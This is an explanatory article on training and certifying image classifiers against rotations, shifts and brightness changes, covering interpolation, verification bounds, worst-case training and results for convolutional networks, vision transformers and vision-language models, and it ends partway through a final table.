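# Training and certifying neural networks against geometric and photometric transformations

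## What does it mean to be robust to a rotation or a change of brightness?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cat" or "stop sign", to a photograph. Most classifiers in use are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with weights adjusted by training on many labelled examples. The network computes a score for each class from the pixel values and predicts the class with the highest score. A robust classifier still predicts the correct class when the photograph changes but its subject remains recognisable.

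Geometric transformations, such as rotation, translation (shifting), scaling, shearing (slanting) and changes of perspective, change where image content appears. Photometric transformations, such as changes of brightness, contrast and hue, change pixel values without moving the content. Blur also counts as photometric because it leaves content in place, although it mixes neighbouring pixels.

Cameras produce all of these changes in ordinary use, without an attacker. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) showed in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that ordinary classifiers perform poorly under even small rotations and shifts. This matters in aviation, for example, and Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, wrote *Certified geometric robustness* with a focus on networks that detect the runway while an aircraft is landing.

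Researchers have responded by training networks on transformed images and by certifying them. Training this way often helps but guarantees nothing. Certifying a network means proving mathematically that a prediction holds for every transformation in a stated range. Some certification methods compute guaranteed bounds on the network's scores. Others, called randomized smoothing, take a vote among the network's predictions on many randomly transformed copies of the input and give a guarantee that holds with high probability. With either approach, proving that a prediction holds for every rotation up to 10 degrees requires specifying exactly how a rotation changes a grid of pixels, which is more complicated than it looks.

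### The attack space

Write $x$ for an image with pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and $\theta$ for the transformation parameters: the few numbers, such as an angle or two shifts, that fix a transformation. $T(x,\theta)$ is the transformed image. If $B$ is the allowed range of parameters, say all angles from −10° to 10°, then the attack space is the set of all images that the range can produce from $x$:

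$$\Omega_B(x) = \{\,T(x,\theta) : \theta \in B\,\}$$

A network $f$ with scores $f_1, f_2, \dots$ is robust at an image $x$ of class $y$ if $f_y(x') > f_j(x')$ for every image $x'$ in $\Omega_B(x)$ and every other class $j$. The term comes from research on deliberate attacks, but the definition does not require an attacker. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition, written out pixel by pixel.

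Rotating an image through a range of angles traces a curve in the space of images, and shifting it in two independent directions traces a surface. Both have far fewer dimensions than the space that contains them. A 28 × 28 greyscale image has 784 pixels, so its rotated versions form a one-dimensional curve in a 784-dimensional space.

### Where a rotated pixel comes from

Rotating a grid moves almost every pixel to a place between grid points. Software therefore works backwards: for each position in the new image it computes the position in the old image that lands there, and looks up the value at that source position. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) give these inverse mappings in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*. With the origin at the image centre, $u$ pointing right and $v$ pointing up, they are:

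| Transformation | Parameters | Source position of the pixel at $(u, v)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, anticlockwise | angle $\varphi$ | $(u\cos\varphi + v\sin\varphi,\; v\cos\varphi - u\sin\varphi)$ |
| Translation | shifts $\Delta u, \Delta v$ | $(u - \Delta u,\; v - \Delta v)$ |
| Scaling | factor $1+\lambda$ | $(u/(1+\lambda),\; v/(1+\lambda))$ |
| Horizontal shearing | factor $\gamma$ | $(u - \gamma v,\; v)$ |

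If we rotate an image 10° anticlockwise, the source position for the pixel two steps to the right of the centre, at (2, 0), is $(2\cos 10°, -2\sin 10°)$, or (1.970, −0.347). The source is slightly lower than the pixel because an anticlockwise rotation moves content on the right upwards.

There is no pixel at (1.970, −0.347). It lies between four of them, and bilinear interpolation mixes the four, giving each a weight that falls off linearly with horizontal and with vertical distance. In general, for a source position $(u', v')$,

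$$x'(u,v) = \sum_{m,n} x(m,n)\cdot\max(0,\,1-|u'-m|)\cdot\max(0,\,1-|v'-n|)$$

where $(m,n)$ runs over all pixel positions. All but (at most) four terms of the sum are zero. With some invented pixel values, the calculation for this pixel goes as follows.

| Neighbour | Horizontal factor | Vertical factor | Weight | Pixel value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.970 | 0.653 | 0.633 | 0.9 | 0.570 |
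| (1, 0) | 0.030 | 0.653 | 0.020 | 0.8 | 0.016 |
| (2, −1) | 0.970 | 0.347 | 0.337 | 0.2 | 0.067 |
| (1, −1) | 0.030 | 0.347 | 0.011 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

The new value is 0.654, compared with 0.9 in the unrotated image. Between 0° and 10° the value does not change linearly, because the weights contain products of sines and cosines. At 30° the source position reaches (1.732, −1), exactly on a row of the grid, and beyond that angle a different set of four neighbours determines the value. The pixel value is continuous at such a crossing, but its slope can jump, as Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) note in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*. Each pixel of a rotated image is therefore a different curved, kinked function of the angle.

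Some source positions fall outside the original picture, typically those for the corners of a rotated image, so a padding rule has to supply their values. Yang and colleagues fill with zeros (black) by default, but their method also works with the border pixels repeated outwards. Another option is to mirror the image at its border. Engstrom and colleagues found that networks trained with black padding and tested with mirrored padding, or the reverse, lost a good deal of accuracy.

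Even "black outside the frame" can be defined in more than one way. In the formula above, a source position half a pixel beyond the border still gets half the border pixel's value. *TSS* (2020), a paper on certifying classifiers against particular transformations, sets everything outside the frame to zero, so the value drops abruptly instead of gradually. A proof under one convention does not automatically hold under the other.

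### Brightness and contrast

Photometric changes are easier to write down, since every pixel stays put. For a contrast parameter $\alpha$ and a brightness offset $\beta$, Yang and colleagues use

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}\big((1+\alpha)\,x + \beta\big)$$

where clip replaces anything below 0 by 0 and anything above 1 by 1. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a pixel of 0.6 becomes 0.71. A pixel of 0.95 would become 1.095 and clips to 1, so detail in the brightest regions can vanish.

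When geometric and photometric changes are combined, their order must also be specified. Batten and colleagues find the source position, interpolate, and then adjust contrast and brightness. A positive $\beta$ therefore also brightens the black corners left by a rotation, to a value of $\beta$.

### Why a limit on each pixel's change is a poor substitute

Much of the literature on robust networks describes perturbations with an $\ell_p$ ball, the set of all images within some distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. With the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the ball contains every image in which no pixel's value changes by more than $\varepsilon$. Verifiers can handle such a set easily, so it would be convenient to certify a ball large enough to contain the rotated or shifted images.

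If a 28 × 28 image has a black left half and a white right half, moving the edge one pixel to the left changes only one column of 28 pixels, from 0 to 1. A person would barely notice. But the smallest $\ell_\infty$ ball around the original image that contains the shifted one has radius 1. That ball contains every possible 28 × 28 image, including clear examples of every other class, so no classifier that ever outputs two different labels is robust over it.

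The Euclidean norm ($\ell_2$) does somewhat better, but still not well. The shifted image is $\sqrt{28} \approx 5.3$ away, and the ball of that radius also contains every image that inverts any 28 pixels, so it doesn't capture the fact that these 28 changes form one straight column. Durand and colleagues argue that, in general, a large enough ball may well contain the transformed images, but it discards the constraints that define the transformation, and the resulting bounds are too loose to prove anything.

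The ball works better for brightness. An offset of up to 0.1 fits inside an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.1, so a proof for the ball would cover it. But the ball is still far larger than necessary, because it includes images in which each pixel brightens or darkens independently, whereas a brightness change shifts all pixels together. The images that a brightness change can produce lie on a single line through image space, bent where pixel values are clipped. A network can be robust everywhere on that line and still fail at many other points in the ball.

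### Four accuracies, often confused

Accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly. Once transformations enter, four different quantities go by that name:

- Clean accuracy counts the untouched images.
- Average-case accuracy uses parameters drawn at random from the allowed range.
- Worst-case accuracy counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under every allowed transformation.
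- Certified accuracy counts an image only if some method has proven that it meets the worst-case standard.

If a network misclassifies an image at 1% of the angles, its average accuracy on that image is still 99%, but its worst-case accuracy is zero. Engstrom and colleagues found a large gap between the two measures for one standard network on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy was 92.6% on the original images, 60.9% under random rotations and shifts, and 2.8% when they took the worst of a grid of rotations and shifts for each image.

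Nobody can usually measure worst-case accuracy directly. What people can do is trap it between two numbers:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{worst-case accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under tested transformations}$$

The number on the right counts an image as robust if none of the parameters tried made the network fail, so any error makes it too high. The number on the left is too low whenever a proof fails because the method lacks precision or time. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, likewise describes attacks as approaching one quantity from above and verification as approaching it from below.

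Measured robustness can be higher or lower than true robustness. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give the example of a handwritten eight in which each pixel may change slightly. A gradient-based search of 200 steps, repeated from 10 random starting points, found no change that fooled the network, but an exhaustive search found one that made the network label the image a two. Their own measurements can understate robustness, because they count an image as a failure when the solver runs out of time.

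### The angles between the test angles

Rotations have few parameters to search, just one angle and perhaps two shifts, so it is practical to test a grid of values. Engstrom and colleagues tried 31 evenly spaced angles from −30° to 30° with five values for each shift, which gives 775 combinations per image. This is a far better test than a handful of random tries, but it is not exhaustive. The angles are 2° apart, and correct predictions at 4° and 6° do not guarantee a correct prediction at 5°.

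A network can misclassify a photograph rotated by one angle and classify it correctly at a larger one. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the angles that fool a network for 50 random photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of web images, and the failures fell in separate ranges with correct predictions in between. A range can be narrower than the spacing of the grid of test angles, so the grid can miss it. Halving the spacing halves the width of the gaps but doubles their number, so a finer grid can still miss failures.

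Sampling angles can form part of a proof when combined with a Lipschitz constant, a proven limit on how fast the scores change with the angle. Suppose the correct class leads by 0.5 at 4°, and the lead provably cannot shrink by more than 0.2 per degree. Then the prediction holds at every angle less than 2.5° away. The samples alone do not provide this limit, and much of the work is in proving one small enough to be useful.

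### What a verifier's answer is worth

A verifier takes a network, an image and a range of transformations, and checks whether a property holds. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three results: the property holds, it is violated, or the answer is unknown. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "holds". It is complete if it never returns "unknown" and every "violated" is a real violation. *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) adds that a complete verifier settles each case given enough time and computing power, but the amount needed may be impractical.

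Soundness alone is cheap. A program that returns "unknown" for every input is sound, and useless. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) puts the trade in terms of errors: soundness rules out missed violations and tolerates false alarms, while completeness rules out the false alarms. (Readers who go to the literature should watch the labels. That survey calls a missed violation a false negative, and Li and colleagues, who count a correct certificate as a positive, call the same mistake a false positive.)

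Complete verification is NP-complete for the common type of network, so no known algorithm avoids exponential running time on the hardest cases. Li and colleagues conclude that complete methods do not scale to networks of ordinary size, and that the faster incomplete methods tend to give loose bounds. When an incomplete verifier fails to certify an image, the network may be fragile there, or the bounds may be too loose. Certificates from randomized smoothing can be wrong with a small probability that the user sets in advance. Li and colleagues call this probabilistic verification, while Yang and colleagues use the harsher term "unsound".

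### Bounding the images, then the network

Verifiers that compute bounds for geometric transformations first enclose the attack space in a simpler set, then push that set through the network to bound the scores.

Yang and colleagues apply the enclosing step to a 3 × 3 image that is enlarged or shrunk by up to 2%. Each source coordinate becomes an interval. The source of the top left pixel, at (−1, 1), lies between 0.98 and 1.02 steps from the centre both horizontally and vertically, so the pixel's old value gets a weight between 0.96 and 1, and its neighbours get weights between 0 and 0.02. Its value goes from 0.55 to the interval [0.53, 0.57]. The centre pixel doesn't move, so its value stays at exactly 0.49.

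The upper end, 0.57, is unreachable. The corner pixel and its three neighbours have values of 0.55, 0.50, 0.53 and 0.49, and no weighted average of those exceeds 0.55. The interval calculation overshoots because it takes the largest possible value of each weight at once, although the weights cannot all be large together. The enclosure is still safe because it contains every real scaled image, but it is less precise. Completeness is also easily lost at this stage, because a complete network verifier may find an image inside the enclosure that the network misclassifies but that no scaling produces.

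For the network itself the simplest technique is interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries a lower and an upper bound for each value through the layers. A linear layer computes $Wx + b$. Gowal and colleagues write each interval as a midpoint $\mu$ and a radius $r$ and update them as

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix of absolute values. The usual next operation is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. It never decreases as its input grows, so one applies it to both ends of the interval. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

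For example, suppose a toy network takes two pixels with values 0.7 and 0.3. If the brightness offset $\beta$ can range from −0.1 to 0.1, the first pixel lies in [0.6, 0.8] and the second in [0.2, 0.4]. The linear layer computes $z_1 = x_1 - x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 + x_2 - 1$.

| | Midpoint | Radius | Interval | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | [0.2, 0.6] | [0.2, 0.6] |
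| $z_2$ | 0.7 + 0.3 − 1 = 0 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | [−0.2, 0.2] | [0, 0.2] |

Suppose the score of the correct class is the first output after the ReLU, and the score of the wrong class is the second output plus 0.05. A certificate requires the lowest possible score of the correct class to exceed the highest possible score of every other class. Here the lowest score of the correct class is 0.2 and the highest score of the wrong class is 0.25, so the margin is −0.05 and the result is "unknown".

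The network is still robust. Brightness moves both pixels together, so $z_1$ is always 0.4 and the true margin never drops below 0.15. IBP treats the pixels as independent, so its bound has the same fault as the $\ell_\infty$ ball: it includes cases where one pixel darkens while the other brightens.

One fix is parameter splitting, which cuts the range of $\beta$ in two and certifies each half separately. The guaranteed margin is 0.25 for $\beta$ between −0.1 and 0, and 0.05 for $\beta$ between 0 and 0.1. Both margins are positive and the halves cover the whole range, so this proves robustness for every $\beta$ in the range, which testing a grid of offsets would not do.

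The other repair is to keep track of how each pixel depends on the parameter. Cohen and colleagues describe methods that bound each pixel by straight lines in the parameter, of the form $A\theta + B$, and note that IBP is the special case with slope $A = 0$. In the toy network the pixels are $0.7 + \beta$ and $0.3 + \beta$, so $\beta$ cancels in $z_1$, and $z_2$ equals $2\beta$. Over the allowed range, the ReLU's output for $z_2$ never exceeds the straight line $\beta + 0.1$. Replacing a bent or curved function by such lines is called linear relaxation. The margin is then at least $0.4 - (\beta + 0.1) - 0.05 = 0.25 - \beta$, which is never less than 0.15, so this method finds the true worst case without splitting.

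## How much does training on rotated and shifted images help?

A verifier can only certify predictions that are robust, and ordinary training produces few of them. The standard CIFAR10 network scored 2.8% on a grid of rotations and shifts, so even a perfect verifier could certify at most 2.8% of the test images. Certifying more requires a more robust network, and the obvious way to get one is to train on rotated and shifted images.

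### Three training objectives

Standard training adjusts a network's weights to minimise the average loss over the training images. The loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures how badly the scores $f(x)$ fit the correct class $y$. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. It is near 0 for a confident correct prediction and grows without limit for a confident wrong one.

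Random augmentation transforms each image at random every time it comes up in training. Writing $\mathbb{E}$ for an average and drawing $\theta$ uniformly from the allowed range $B$, the objective is

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim B}\;\ell\big(f(T(x,\theta)),\,y\big)$$

This rewards average-case accuracy, and failures at a few angles add little to the loss.

To target the worst case, one would replace the inner average by a maximum over all of $B$. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly, and Engstrom and colleagues point out that even a grid search for every training image could make training 100 or 1,000 times slower. They used a cheap approximation, worst-of-$k$ training, which draws $k$ random transformations of the image and trains on the one with the highest loss:

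$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k\sim B}\;\max_{i\le k}\;\ell\big(f(T(x,\theta_i)),\,y\big)$$

With $k=1$ this is random augmentation. Suppose a network fails on 5% of the parameter range for some image. One random draw has a 5% chance of hitting a failure, while ten draws have a chance of $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, of hitting at least one. With $k=10$, each training step runs the network forwards ten times, then computes the weight adjustment once as usual. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that this takes roughly six times as much computation as standard training.

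The third objective adds a penalty when the network's output changes between an image and its transformed version:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\max_{\theta\in B} D\big(f(x),\,f(T(x,\theta))\big)\Big]$$

$D$ measures the disagreement between two outputs, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty term doesn't involve the label. In practice, the maximum again comes from a few random draws or another approximate search.

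### What augmentation and worst-of-10 training achieved

Engstrom and colleagues compared the first two objectives on MNIST (small images of handwritten digits), CIFAR10 and ImageNet. They allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10% of the image width (3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR10, 24 for ImageNet), and filled the empty space with black. They also trained some networks on a wider range, up to 40° and about 13%, but tested every network on the original range. The table gives accuracy in percent on untouched images and on the worst of the 775 grid points.

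| Training | MNIST clean | MNIST grid | CIFAR10 clean | CIFAR10 grid | ImageNet clean | ImageNet grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.3 | 26.0 | 92.6 | 2.8 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
| Random augmentation | 99.5 | 95.8 | 90.0 | 58.9 | 66.0 | 32.9 |
| Random augmentation, wider range | 99.3 | 97.0 | 88.8 | 61.7 | 66.2 | 33.9 |
| Worst-of-10 | 99.5 | 97.3 | 91.3 | 69.2 | 76.1 | 52.8 |
| Worst-of-10, wider range | 99.4 | 97.9 | 91.0 | 71.2 | 74.6 | 50.2 |

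On MNIST, random augmentation nearly solves the problem. On CIFAR10, it solves only the average case. The augmented network correctly classified 90.9% of randomly transformed images, slightly more than of untransformed ones, but only 58.9% at the worst grid point. Worst-of-10 training raised worst-case accuracy by about another ten points and lost less accuracy on untransformed images.

The ImageNet results are odd. Augmentation raised grid accuracy by 1.5 points but lowered clean accuracy by ten, and it lowered accuracy under the worst shift alone, without rotation, from 60.4% to 45.7%. Worst-of-10 training also uses only transformed images, yet it kept clean accuracy at 76.1%. This suggests that the loss of clean accuracy can't be explained just by upright photographs being unusual inputs for a network trained on tilted ones with black corners.

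The 1.5 points also understate the overall effect of augmentation, because the standard recipes for CIFAR10 and ImageNet already include random cropping, which shifts the content. When Engstrom and colleagues removed the cropping, grid accuracy on ImageNet dropped from 31.4% to 16.5%.

Rotations and shifts reduce accuracy far more together than separately. The standard CIFAR10 network's accuracy was 66.2% under the worst shift, 24.7% under the worst rotation and 2.8% under the worst combination. Testing each transformation alone would have made the network look much more robust than it is.

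### Why following the gradient misses the worst rotation

First-order methods are the standard tool for attacks that alter each pixel slightly. They compute the gradient, the direction of change that raises the loss fastest, take a small step in that direction and repeat. Rotation with bilinear interpolation also has a gradient, so the same method can search over angles and shifts. Engstrom and colleagues ran 200 such steps from a random starting point and compared the resulting accuracy with that under simpler searches, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

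| Transformation tested | MNIST, standard | CIFAR10, standard | CIFAR10, augmented | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 92.6 | 90.0 | 76.0 | 66.0 |
| One random draw | 94.2 | 60.9 | 90.9 | 63.4 | 68.6 |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.8 | 62.7 | 85.9 | 63.1 | 66.1 |
| Worst of 10 random draws | 73.3 | 20.1 | 79.9 | 47.8 | 50.6 |
| Worst of 775 grid points | 26.0 | 2.8 | 58.9 | 31.4 | 32.9 |

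For the standard CIFAR10 and ImageNet networks, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy about as much as a single random draw, and ten random draws lowered it much more. Testing the CIFAR10 network with gradient steps alone would give an accuracy of 62.7%, although its worst-case accuracy is at most 2.8%.

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against rotation and shift to find out why. The surface has many separate peaks, most of them low, and a gradient search climbs the nearest one and stops there. On MNIST the surface has fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient gives no direction to follow. Earlier work found that per-pixel searches from different starting points end at similarly high losses, so per-pixel attacks don't usually have this problem. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that the small number of parameters causes it. Intuitively, a search over thousands of pixels nearly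 always has some direction that still increases the loss, whereas a search over one angle and two shifts easily gets stuck.

The small number of parameters also makes grid search practical, and it finds most of the failures. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, compared the 775-point grid with one of 7,500 points. On the larger grid, accuracy fell from 70.4% to 68.3% for a CIFAR10 network with worst-of-10 training, and by between about 0.4 and 2.5 points for other networks. The 775-point figures are therefore somewhat too high, but far closer to the truth than the gradient figures.

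### Voting over transformed copies

Networks do much better on random transformations than on the worst one, and Engstrom and colleagues used this at test time. They made several copies of the input image, each randomly rotated by up to 15° and shifted by up to 5% of its size, ran the network on every copy and returned the most common answer. If an attacker has picked an angle at which the network fails, most copies will be at other angles, where the network may well be right.

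Voting combined with worst-of-10 training on the wider range raised CIFAR10 grid accuracy from 71.2% to 81.5% and clean accuracy from 91.0% to 93.4%. The wider range probably matters because an image already rotated by 30° can end up at 45° in some copies. On ImageNet, voting with ordinary worst-of-10 training gave the best result, 56.5%, compared with 52.8% without voting.

Voting helps little when the network is already poor on random transformations. With standard training, it cut clean accuracy on CIFAR10 from 92.6% to 80.4% and raised grid accuracy only to 7.9%, and on MNIST it lowered grid accuracy from 26.0% to 18.8%. It also multiplies the computation for each prediction by the number of transformed copies. These measured accuracies come with no guarantee, but randomized smoothing uses such a vote to prove robustness.

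### Penalising disagreement

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml tested the third objective on CIFAR10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. One of their choices for $D$ was the squared distance between the two score vectors. Another was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the class probabilities $p$ for one image with the probabilities $q$ for the other:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

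It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. In the table, each penalty is added to the training method named beside it, and "equivariant" refers to an architecture discussed below.

| Network and training | CIFAR10 clean | CIFAR10 grid | SVHN clean | SVHN grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1 | 9.5 | 95.5 | 18.9 |
| Random augmentation | 89.9 | 58.3 | 94.0 | 82.6 |
| Random augmentation + KL penalty | 89.5 | 73.2 | 96.2 | 90.9 |
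| Worst-of-10 | 91.8 | 71.2 | 96.0 | 90.4 |
| Worst-of-10 + KL penalty | 90.4 | 77.5 | 96.1 | 92.7 |
| Gradient search + KL penalty | 90.0 | 78.9 | 96.1 | 92.4 |
| Equivariant, standard augmentation | 93.4 | 16.9 | 96.1 | 25.1 |
| Equivariant, rotations added | 93.1 | 71.6 | 95.1 | 84.9 |

The improvement that took the least computation was a penalty on a single random transformation (third row). It did slightly better on the grid than worst-of-10 training without a penalty, with a fraction of the computation. Adding the penalty to worst-of-10 training removed 22% of the remaining errors on CIFAR10. Drawing 20 transformations instead of 10 hardly helped. With one version of the penalty, it raised grid accuracy from 77.3% to 77.5%.

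(A caution about these numbers: the penalty's weight $\lambda$ was the one that gave the best grid accuracy on the test images themselves, which flatters the result a little. The gains held over a wide range of weights, though, so this can't account for most of them.)

There is also a theoretical case for the penalty. Suppose a network's outputs differ across the transformed versions of one image. The worst-case loss depends only on the worst of these outputs, so replacing them all with the one with the lowest expected loss would reduce the worst-case loss. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml prove that, for a flexible enough network and unlimited data, the lowest worst-case loss therefore requires the same output on every version. If transforming an image also never changes its correct label, such a network is optimal on untransformed images too, and robustness need not reduce clean accuracy.

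The proof assumes that every image belongs to exactly one family of transformed versions. This is a fair assumption for rotations but not for $\ell_p$ balls, which overlap, and other researchers have constructed examples with $\ell_p$ balls where robustness reduces accuracy. Results on SVHN matched the theory, with clean accuracy rising from 95.5% to 96.1% under worst-of-10 training with the KL penalty, but on CIFAR10 it fell from 92.1% to 90.4%. SVHN fits the theorem's conditions better because house numbers appear at many tilts in the original photographs. The theorem also assumes unlimited training data, which no real dataset provides.

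### Gradient search as a training method

Gradient search gave the best CIFAR10 result in the table, even though it works badly as an attack. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml used five gradient steps per image during training. When they attacked a CIFAR10 network trained this way without a penalty, gradient steps left its accuracy at 89.9%, while the grid reduced it to 69.7%. The gradient search therefore missed most of the failures, yet training with it helped nearly as much as worst-of-10 training. This is probably because each search starts from a random transformation, so training still covers the whole range, with a small push towards harder cases.

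Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, had earlier built a gradient method called ManiFool, which looks for the smallest transformation that changes a network's label. Let $J$ be the matrix whose columns record how the pixels change when each transformation parameter increases slightly, and let $\nabla f$ be the gradient of the current class's lead with respect to the pixels. Each step moves the parameters in the direction

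$$u=-(J^{T}J)^{-1}J^{T}\,\nabla f$$

At each step, ManiFool applies the small transformation whose effect on the pixels is closest to the pixel change that would shrink the original label's lead fastest. It stops when the label changes. The size of the resulting transformation is the length of the path through image space, divided by the norm of the original image. The network's invariance score is the average size over many images, so a higher score means that larger transformations are needed to change the label.

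Kanbak and colleagues took a trained CIFAR10 network and trained it further on images transformed by ManiFool. After one pass through the data, its score rose from 1.13 to 1.78. The same amount of extra training gave 1.55 with random transformations of similar size and 1.10 with plain images, so random transformations produced about two thirds of the gain. Clean accuracy fell by 0.6%.

The score comes from the same search that produced the training images, so part of the rise could be the network becoming harder for ManiFool to fool rather than more robust. Errors on random transformations of a fixed, fairly large size also dropped by more than 20%, which is some independent evidence of real improvement. Kanbak and colleagues also compared ManiFool with a near-exhaustive search, and the two agreed closely when rotation, shift and scale varied together (scores of 1.26 and 1.25), but this was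 for a small network on MNIST. Engstrom and colleagues doubted that ManiFool comes near the true worst case on harder images, and judged training with it less effective than worst-of-10 training.

### Building the symmetry into the network

Another approach is to design the network to handle a transformation correctly whatever its weights are. A layer is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in the same way, and a classifier is invariant if transforming its input does not change its prediction. Stacking equivariant layers and averaging over all positions at the end gives an invariant classifier.

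Convolutional networks, the kind in all the experiments above, are not invariant to shifts in practice, even though they apply the same small filter at every position. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, showed that one fixed, imperceptible change could fool networks of the time on about 30% of images. Such networks shrink the image between layers by keeping only about every second value, and which values they keep depends on how the content lines up with the grid. Augmentation can provide at most partial invariance, which Azulay and Weiss distinguish from full invariance because it holds only for patterns similar to those in the training set.

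For rotations, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml tested G-ResNet44, which is equivariant by design to 90° turns, mirror reflections and shifts. Its grid accuracy on CIFAR10 was 16.9%, as the design does not cover the smaller rotations, between 0° and 30°, used in the test. With random rotations added to its training, it reached 71.6%, compared with 58.3% for an ordinary network with the same augmentation. This was about level with an ordinary network trained with the disagreement penalty on random draws. On SVHN, the ordinary network with the penalty did better, at 90.9% against 84.9% for G-ResNet44 with augmentation. The study did not include an equivariant network trained with the penalty, so combining the two might improve accuracy further.

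A spatial transformer instead uses a small extra network to estimate how an image has been transformed, then rotates and shifts the image back before classification. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml trained such an estimator separately for CIFAR10. When the module had to undo the rotation on the image it received, with the corners already cut off, grid accuracy was only 44.9% if the estimator's training images were padded with black and 42.8% if their borders were mirrored. The paper also reports 83.1% and 84.3% for the same two settings, which look like its best CIFAR10 figures, but these were obtained by subtracting the estimated transformation from the true one and applying only the remainder to the original image, which a deployed system never has.

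### Vision transformers

These results all date from 2017 to 2019. Since then, most large image models have moved to vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers, and combine information across all the patches with an operation called attention. Few studies appear to have measured the worst-case accuracy of vision transformers, and the best of these cover only shifts.

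In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) tested transformers on ImageNet images 224 pixels wide, under all shifts of up to 6 pixels in each direction. The shifts were cyclic, so pixels that left one side of the image reappeared on the other. At the worst shift, XCiT-Small's accuracy fell from 82.0% to 70.9%, and the smaller XCiT-Nano's fell from 70.4% to 50.9%. These shifts were much smaller than the 24 pixels that Engstrom and colleagues allowed, and the images were not rotated.

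A one-pixel shift alters the contents of every patch, and most transformers also tag each patch with its absolute position. Michaeli and Soudry removed the tags and filtered out fine detail before each reduction in resolution, so that the result no longer depends on how content lines up with the grid. They kept XCiT's type of attention, which belongs to a family with the form

$$\text{output}=Q\,g(K^{T}V)$$

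where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are tables computed from the patches, with one row per position, and $g$ is any function. Every entry of $K^{T}V$ is a sum over all positions, and moving the rows round in a circle doesn't change a sum. Only $Q$ moves, so the output moves with the content. The redesigned XCiT-Small scored 81.8% on untouched images and 81.3% at the worst shift. It also held up better than the other models tested when the shift came from moving a crop window, as a camera movement would. Training took 487 hours on eight processors, compared with 69 for the original.

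Rotation is harder to build into the architecture. *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) notes that convolutional networks can be exactly rotation-equivariant by construction, whereas positional encodings break this equivariance in transformers. It aims for a weaker property, that a small rotation changes the encodings only slightly. *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers* (2025) instead revives the spatial transformer by building it into a vision transformer.

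### Large pretrained models

Even models trained on very large datasets can change their predictions when an image shifts by one pixel. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested DINOv2, an image encoder trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images, and OpenCLIP, trained on two billion images with captions. They moved the crop window and measured how often the predicted class stayed the same under the worst shift, whether or not it was correct. With a one-pixel shift, DINOv2 kept its prediction for 93.5% of images and OpenCLIP for 85.4%. With a shift size of nine pixels, the figures were 84.2% and 65.3%. The figures for ResNet50, a much smaller convolutional network from 2015, were 86.5% and 69.8%, both higher than OpenCLIP's.

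They also offer a remedy that needs no retraining. It scores every possible crop of the image with a fixed formula and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the network. Two photographs that differ by a small shift share most of their crops, so the same crop usually scores highest in both. With this step, DINOv2 kept its prediction under the worst one-pixel shift for 98.7% of images, and its accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%.

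*What DINO saw* (2026) includes one measurement of DINOv2 under rotation, on the task of labelling each pixel with the object it belongs to. The overlap score between predicted and true regions was 0.762 on ordinary images, 0.760 after a cyclic shift and 0.456 after a 90° rotation. The rotation result can't be compared with the grid accuracies because 90° is far outside the 30° range and is a single fixed transformation rather than a worst case.

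Recent work has focused more on vision-language models, which respond in words to questions about images. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, rotated images by 30° either way and, separately, shifted them sideways by up to 16 pixels. They counted the images for which at least one version changed the model's answer.

| Model | Answer changed by rotation | Answer changed by shift |
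|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30% | 24% |
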